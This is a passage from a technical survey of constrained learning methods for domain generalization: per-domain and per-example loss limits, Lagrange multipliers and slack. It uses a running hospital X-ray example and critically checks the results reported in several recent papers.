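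Tsibulsky and colleagues recover a finite dimension by restricting the domains instead. They assume that the features for each label follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in every domain, and that only its centre and overall width vary between domains. The number of domains needed then grows with the number of features, the square of the number of labels and one over the square of the tolerated failure rate. For ten features, two labels and a failure rate of 10%, that is over 5,000 domains if the unknown constant is 1.

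In the simulation with ten features, SET-COVER trained on 25 domains and still reached the required recall on new ones. When every domain also had its own randomly oriented distribution, which breaks the assumption, SET-COVER reached that recall on 92% of new domains, compared with 39% for average-risk training. With 50 features, the figures were 68% and 52%. The bound covers the worst possible population, and these populations were evidently much easier.

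### Is success on every training domain necessary?

The theory so far treats the domains as black boxes. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) study what a model must do to generalize from a few domains, given some knowledge of how the data arise. They assume that each input mixes causal features, which determine the label, with environmental features, which only accompany it. In an X-ray, the state of the lung would be causal and the scanner's contrast environmental. They also assume unlimited data from every training domain, so sample size is not a concern.

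Their target is a model that has the lowest possible loss on every domain at the same time. Such a model must obviously be optimal on each training domain, which makes this a necessary condition. It isn't sufficient, since a model can do as well as possible at A, B and C by relying on something that changes at D. Vuong and colleagues prove that any one of three additions would make it sufficient, provided that the training domains together contain every causal feature:

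- the model's internal representation of the input responds only to the causal features;
- the training domains contain every combination of causal and environmental features;
- the model is also optimal on versions of the training data altered in every way that leaves the causes intact.

A developer can't verify any of these with a few training domains. A second necessary condition is that the representation must keep all the information about the causal features, because no classifier built on top of it can recover what the network has discarded.

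Vuong and colleagues argue that many methods fail because they sacrifice the necessary conditions to pursue the first addition. Suppose 10% of patients at A have pneumonia and 40% at C. If a method forces the representations of the two hospitals to have the same distribution, the model must predict pneumonia equally often at both. Its error rates at A and C then add up to at least 0.30, so at least one is 0.15 or more.

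The assumption that one model is optimal on all domains is much stronger than anything a threshold requires, because it means zero regret on every domain. None of the X-ray company's models comes near that. M3's regrets are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.05, yet it meets a limit of 0.30 at all three hospitals. If no model is optimal on every domain, it makes little sense to call anything necessary for finding one.

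Requiring optimality does harm on ColoredMNIST. Like Sener and Koltun's constraint, the requirement excludes the model that ignores colour, which misclassifies about a quarter of the digits in every domain. An error limit of 0.30 would admit that model. But if the domain with reversed colours is missing from training, the limit would also admit a model that relies on colour, so the threshold alone would not identify the right model.

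For a threshold, the corresponding necessary condition is that the model stays within the limit on every training domain, and this applies only if the goal covers all domains. If the developer tolerates failure on 5% of domains, a model that fails at one of 50 training hospitals might still meet the goal, because that hospital could belong to the 5%. The condition on the representation is also weaker, because the representation needs only enough information about the causes to keep the error below τ.

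Vuong and colleagues tested their ideas with subspace representation alignment, which aligns the domains only among images to which the model gives the same prediction. This avoids the conflict over label proportions. Formally, the method minimises misalignment subject to the model being optimal on every training domain. On five DomainBed datasets it averaged 64.6%, against 62.6% and 62.0% for two methods that align whole domains or whole classes.

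The paper reports that its method consistently outperformed all the baselines on every dataset, but its own figures contradict this. Two alignment methods scored higher on VLCS, and a third method was more than four points ahead on OfficeHome. The comparison with average-risk training is also uncertain, because the paper gives that baseline an average of 63.3%, while its five listed scores average 62.5%. The claim does hold for versions of the methods that also average the network's parameters during training, where the new method reached 67.9% and the best of the others 66.9%.

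These experiments show that aligning domains more carefully can help a little. Vuong and colleagues required optimality on every training domain and didn't try a looser constraint, so the experiments don't show that optimality is the right one. Limiting the loss on each domain instead would be a small change to the method, and the model could then lose some accuracy at A or B where that accuracy depends on features that D doesn't share.

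## A loss limit for every training example, 2025 to 2026

A hospital can meet a limit on its average loss with a model that is confidently wrong about a few of its patients. To set such a limit, the company also has to know which hospital supplied each image. Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Learning*, put the limit on every training example instead, as if each X-ray were a domain with one image in it. Their problem has no second objective:

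$$\min_h \; 0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(h(x_i), y_i) \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, n$$

Because the objective is constant, all models that meet the limits are equally good. For a classifier with log loss, the loss limit ε sets a minimum probability for the correct label. A limit of 0.51, for example, requires a probability of at least 0.6. A limit of zero requires a probability of 1 for every correct label, so the model must fit the training data perfectly.

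Minimising the highest loss on any single example would reduce that loss as far as possible. Feasible Learning does not reward reducing a loss below ε, which Ramirez and colleagues regard as a protection against overfitting.

### What picks a model when nothing is minimised

Ramirez and colleagues update the multipliers in the same way as for domain limits, but with one multiplier $\lambda_i$ per example. The algorithm then takes a gradient step to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_i \lambda_i \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example *i*. When the company set limits for hospitals, each hospital kept its ordinary share of the average loss even after its multiplier fell to zero. Here there is no average loss, so an example with a multiplier of zero does not affect the step. If every multiplier reaches zero, the losses stop changing the model. In practice, the company's final model therefore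 depends on the initial parameters, the step sizes and the order of the examples.

Suppose three X-rays have losses of 0.30, 0.60 and 2.00, with ε = 0.51 and a step size of 0.1 for the multipliers. After the first update, their multipliers are 0, 0.009 and 0.149, so the third X-ray has 94% of the weight. If its loss then drops to 0.40 and stays there, its multiplier takes 14 more rounds to reach zero. During those rounds, training still puts weight on lowering a loss that is already acceptable. This overshooting weakens the protection against overfitting.

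Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the choice between feasible models by fitting polynomials to 20 noisy points from a cosine wave. With high-degree polynomials, minimising the average squared error gave a curve that followed the noise, and Feasible Learning gave a smoother one. Both curves met all the limits. The optimisation software they used for this example produced the smoother curve, and different software might have produced a different one. A developer who wants a smooth curve would do better to make smoothness the second objective.

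### Slack when the labels conflict

Limits on single examples easily become impossible to meet. Suppose the training data contain the same X-ray four times because four radiologists read it, and three wrote "pneumonia" and one wrote "clear". The model must give all four copies the same probability of pneumonia, *p*. With a loss limit of ε = 0.51, *p* must be at least 0.6 for the copies labelled "pneumonia" and at most 0.4 for the copy labelled "clear". No model can meet both limits, so at least one multiplier keeps growing and can destabilise training.

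Resilient Feasible Learning adds a slack $u_i \ge 0$ to each limit and looks for the smallest slack that makes the problem solvable:

$$\min_{h,\,u} \; \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i u_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(h(x_i), y_i) \le \varepsilon + u_i \text{ for every } i$$

For a given model, the smallest possible slack on an example is the amount by which its loss exceeds ε, so the problem is equivalent to minimising the sum of the squared excesses. In the multiplier update, the slack makes each multiplier lose a small fraction of its value every round, so it settles at α times the excess instead of growing forever.

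As with slack on domains, the answer depends on how the developer measures its size. For the X-ray with four readings, the best values of *p* are:

| What the developer minimises | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Average log loss | 0.75 |
| Total slack | 0.60 |
| Sum of squared slacks | 0.54 |
| Largest slack | 0.50 |

Minimising the average log loss sets *p* to the share of radiologists who saw pneumonia. Minimising total slack meets the limit exactly for the three readings that agree and puts all the slack on the fourth. Squaring the slacks moves *p* further towards the dissenting reading, because each example's pull grows with its excess. An image that exceeds the limit by 10 pulls twenty times as hard as one that exceeds it by 0.5, whereas the two pull equally under total slack. If the large excess comes from a clerical error in the label, squaring gives that error far too much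 influence.

Ramirez and colleagues squared the slack because this makes training more stable and allows stronger convergence guarantees. The weight α doesn't change which model is best, since the objective contains only slack.

### Average and tail losses

Ramirez and colleagues trained one network to classify images from CIFAR-10 and another to estimate people's ages from photographs in UTKFace. They also fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Zephyr with 3 billion, on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The number of limits ranged from 4,438 for the faces to 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The table shows test losses, with ε = 0 for the two image tasks.

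| Task | Training | Average loss | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average-risk | 0.298 | 12.8 |
| | Feasible Learning | 0.332 | 16.1 |
| | Resilient, α = 0.001 | 0.309 | 7.2 |
| UTKFace | Average-risk | 0.417 | 11.1 |
| | Feasible Learning | 0.474 | 12.4 |
| | Resilient, α = 0.001 | 0.379 | 11.4 |
| Llama | Average-risk | 0.395 | 3.4 |
| | Resilient | 0.424 | 2.7 |
| Zephyr | Average-risk | 0.402 | 7.4 |
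| | Resilient | 0.457 | 5.4 |

On CIFAR-10, plain Feasible Learning did worse than average-risk training on both measures. The main text states that high losses became rarer across all tasks, but the appendix reports that average-risk training had the better tail on this one. Loosening the limit to 0.51 didn't help. With that limit, the highest *training* loss was about 5.0, compared with 2.4 for average-risk training, while the average training loss was 0.015. The loss was therefore far above the limit on some images and far below it on most of the others.

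The resilient version with a small α nearly halved the highest test loss. Ramirez and colleagues explain that more multipliers fall to zero when α is small, so the network fits most images less tightly and makes fewer extremely confident mistakes. Since α has no effect on which model is best, this gain comes from the path training takes. Minimising the squared excesses directly is formally the same problem, but it gave only 87.0% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the resilient version and 93.2% for average-risk training.

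The UTKFace data contain repeated photographs labelled with different ages, so no model can meet a loss limit of zero on every example. As expected, plain Feasible Learning did poorly, and adding slack improved the average loss. But in the paper's second set of results for the same limit, plain Feasible Learning has a lower average loss (0.407) than average-risk training (0.449). This reverses the order of the two methods in the first set, so the differences between them may be mostly chance.

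The language models show the clearest trade-off. The resilient version lowered the highest loss but raised the average loss by 7% for Llama and 14% for Zephyr. The practical benefit is less clear. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the better answer being preferred. For the worst pair, Llama's probability rose from about 3% to about 7%, so it still assigned a probability of about 93% to the worse answer being preferred.

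The multipliers can also help a developer find suspicious data. The faces with the largest multipliers included a person of unusual age, a blurred picture and someone who appeared twice with different ages. The network had memorised these examples, so a developer could not have found them by looking for high final losses. A hospital could use the multipliers to decide which X-rays a second radiologist should read.

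### From the training sample to the whole distribution

In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues bring back the average loss as the objective and require the limit to hold for practically every example that the distribution can produce:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell_0(h(x), y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(h(x), y) \le c \text{ with probability one}$$

They want two guarantees from a finite sample. The model should meet the limit on a new example with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now a small tolerance, and its average loss should be within ε of the best that any feasible model can achieve. If the sample is large enough relative to the flexibility of the models, a model that meets the limit on the sample will also meet it on nearly all new examples, but the guarantee about the average is harder to get.

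Their example is a developer who wants a number θ as close to 1 as possible, with a loss of (θ − 1)², but θ must never exceed a random value *x* between 0 and 1. Since *x* can be arbitrarily close to zero, the only safe choice is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. From a sample, the developer would choose the smallest *x* observed. If all values are equally likely, the smallest of 100 is about 0.01 and the loss is about 0.98, close to the true answer. If *x* instead falls below *t* with a probability of about $e^{-1/t}$, small values are so rare that the smallest is still about 0.2 after 100 draws and 0.07 after a million, giving losses of about 0.61 and 0.86. After 100 draws, the chosen θ would exceed the limit on only about one new draw in a hundred. Some developers could tolerate that, but the sample would still lead them to badly underestimate the loss required to meet the limit *everywhere*.

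The multipliers explain the difference. The best multiplier for an example measures how much its limit affects the achievable average loss, divided by the probability of drawing that example. It is very large for examples that matter a lot and almost never turn up. Boero and colleagues prove that if no best multiplier exceeds γ, the error in the estimated optimum of the multiplier problem is at most

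$$2\zeta_0 + \gamma\,\zeta$$

where $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta$ are the ordinary sampling errors for the objective and the limited loss. In the example with θ, all the importance falls on the single point *x* = 0, so no finite γ exists.

A developer can enforce such a bound by capping every multiplier at γ during training. Boero and colleagues show that this is equivalent to allowing slack and adding γ times the average slack to the objective. The cap limits how much one doubtful label can distort the model. A lower cap makes the estimate more reliable but permits more violations. For the X-ray with four readings and a limit of 0.51, a cap of 0.5 gives a probability of pneumonia of 0.67, and a cap of 1 or more gives 0.60.

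For neural networks, the guarantee is approximate in the same ways as the one Chamon and colleagues proved for limits on averages. It also requires losses that are convex in the prediction and a network that can closely match any mixture of networks on almost every input, not just on average.

The experiment used FLORA-Bench, a dataset for predicting whether a team of language-model agents will solve a coding problem. Most of the problems come from the MBPP collection, and the rest come from HumanEval. On HumanEval, limits with a cap of 1 lowered the loss by 11.2% and raised accuracy by 10.0% compared with average-risk training. On MBPP, the loss rose by 41.1% but accuracy fell by only 0.7%. The predictions for MBPP became less confident, but few changed from right to wrong.

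If each collection counts as a domain, this is a gain on the weaker domain, achieved without domain labels. Each HumanEval example kept gaining weight until its own loss met the limit, regardless of how many MBPP examples there were. However, Boero and colleagues compared their method only with average-risk training, so group DRO or a limit for each collection might have done as well.

*Every Sample Counts* applies the idea to the safety of language models. The model's probability of refusing must be above one threshold for every harmful prompt and below another for every harmless one. The paper reports that large violations were less common with per-prompt limits, and that general performance fell little.

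### Predicting the multiplier of a new example

Giving every training example its own multiplier creates many numbers, none of which measures how hard it would be to meet the limits on a new example. *Learning Samples Importance* (Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro, 2026) uses MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and requires the score for the correct digit to exceed each of the nine other scores by at least 1. This gives 540,000 multipliers for a classifier with only 138,282 parameters.

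Their solution is a second network that takes an example as input and predicts its multiplier, so the algorithm doesn't store a separate multiplier for each example. In each round, the algorithm calculates the usual update for the predicted multipliers and then trains this network to reproduce the updated values.

They prove that the main model still comes close to meeting the limits and achieving the best average loss, with an extra error that depends on how well the second network can approximate the best multipliers. The feasibility result bounds only the average violation, so a rare example could still exceed its limit by a large amount. For a new example, the predicted multiplier still estimates how much enforcing that example's limit would raise the average loss. A larger second network can approximate the multipliers more closely but needs more data to predict them reliably.

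The experiments covered MNIST, FLORA-Bench, electricity grids and "unlearning", in which a language model has to forget 400 questions and answers about fictitious authors. The researchers compared the predicted multipliers with those from a separate run that had one multiplier per example. In the table, detection is the chance that a limit affecting the solution gets a higher predicted multiplier than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows agreement on the complete ranking, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect.

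| Task | Limits that affect the solution | Detection | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Electricity grid | 5% | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| FLORA-Bench | 54% | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Unlearning | 80% | 0.71 | −0.05 |

The network was good at recognising which limits matter on three of the tasks, but poor at ranking all the limits. Boero and colleagues point out that most multipliers are close to zero on some tasks, which makes their exact order nearly meaningless. That doesn't explain the unlearning result, where most limits were active. The evaluation examples were also only partly new, because in the procedure the paper describes, the main model trains on all the examples and some are held back only from the multiplier network.

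A further test on MNIST supports interpreting each multiplier as a measure of how much its limit worsens the objective. Adding limits for held-out images worsened the objective more when the predicted multipliers were higher. The pattern was weaker on FLORA-Bench.

The main model usually did about as well as with separate multipliers, except on the electricity grid, where the average violation was 2.70% of the permitted range, compared with 0.49% for separate multipliers. The paper calls the result competitive and reports a generating cost 3.63% below the reference optimum, but the plans were presumably cheaper because they broke more of the limits.

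### Limits on examples and limits on domains

The multiplier network also shows how the two kinds of limit are related. Suppose it sees only which hospital an image came from, so all images from hospital *d* have the same multiplier $\lambda_d$. The penalty then becomes

$$\sum_i \lambda_{d(i)}\,(\ell_i - \varepsilon) = \sum_d n_d\,\lambda_d\,(\hat{R}_d - \varepsilon)$$

where $d(i)$ is the hospital that supplied image *i*, $n_d$ is the number of its images and $\hat{R}_d$ is their average loss. This is the penalty for a limit on each hospital's average. According to *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), Narasimhan and others had observed the general effect in 2020, when they found that a multiplier network with too little capacity in effect enforces averages of the limits. A network of intermediate capacity could therefore act like a set of domain limits for groups that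 nobody has labelled, although the developer wouldn't know which groups.

A limit that holds for every example also gives a broader guarantee than one that holds for every hospital's average. If no X-ray of the kinds seen at A, B or C has a loss above ε, the average loss stays within ε at any hospital that sees only those kinds, in any proportions. Hospital D could treat only the types of patient hardest to diagnose at A, and the limit would still hold. A limit on hospital averages covers only mixtures of the three hospitals' existing patient populations. But the broader guarantee weakens quickly when a few examples exceed the limit. If 1% of cases at A exceed it, and such cases are twenty times as common at D, the limit doesn't cover a fifth of D's patients. Neither kind of limit covers X-rays from a new scanner if they differ from those seen at A, B and C.

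Noisy labels are the main argument for domain limits. For the X-ray with four readings, a probability of 0.75 has an average log loss of 0.56, so a model with accurate probabilities could meet a limit of 0.60 at a hospital full of such images. With a single limit on the loss of each example, the company would have to raise ε to 1.39, the loss on the dissenting reading, to allow the same prediction. A model could then pass by giving the correct label a probability of just 0.25 on *every* X-ray. The domain limit of 0.60 would reject that model and still allow for unavoidable disagreement between readings.

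Subtracting the best attainable loss helps with noisy hospitals but not with individual mislabeled images. Even a model built for hospital C errs on a quarter of its images, and that error rate measures the hospital's noise. For a single image, however, some model in a flexible class always predicts the recorded label with near certainty, even if the label is wrong. The best attainable loss is then about zero, so subtracting it has almost no effect. Slack and capped multipliers reduce the damage, but they don't distinguish a wrong label from a rare patient whose X-ray is hard to read.

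Large networks can memorise their training examples, so the company has to check either kind of limit on held-out images. It can count violations of a limit on examples without hospital labels, but it needs those labels to learn whether the violations are concentrated at one hospital.

None of the experiments in *Feasible Learning*, *Everywhere Learning* or *Learning Samples Importance* tests a model on a domain it wasn't trained on. HumanEval and MBPP come closest to being separate domains, but both were in the training set. Training on one and testing on the other would be a simple start, but two collections are too few to show how often a limit holds on new ones.
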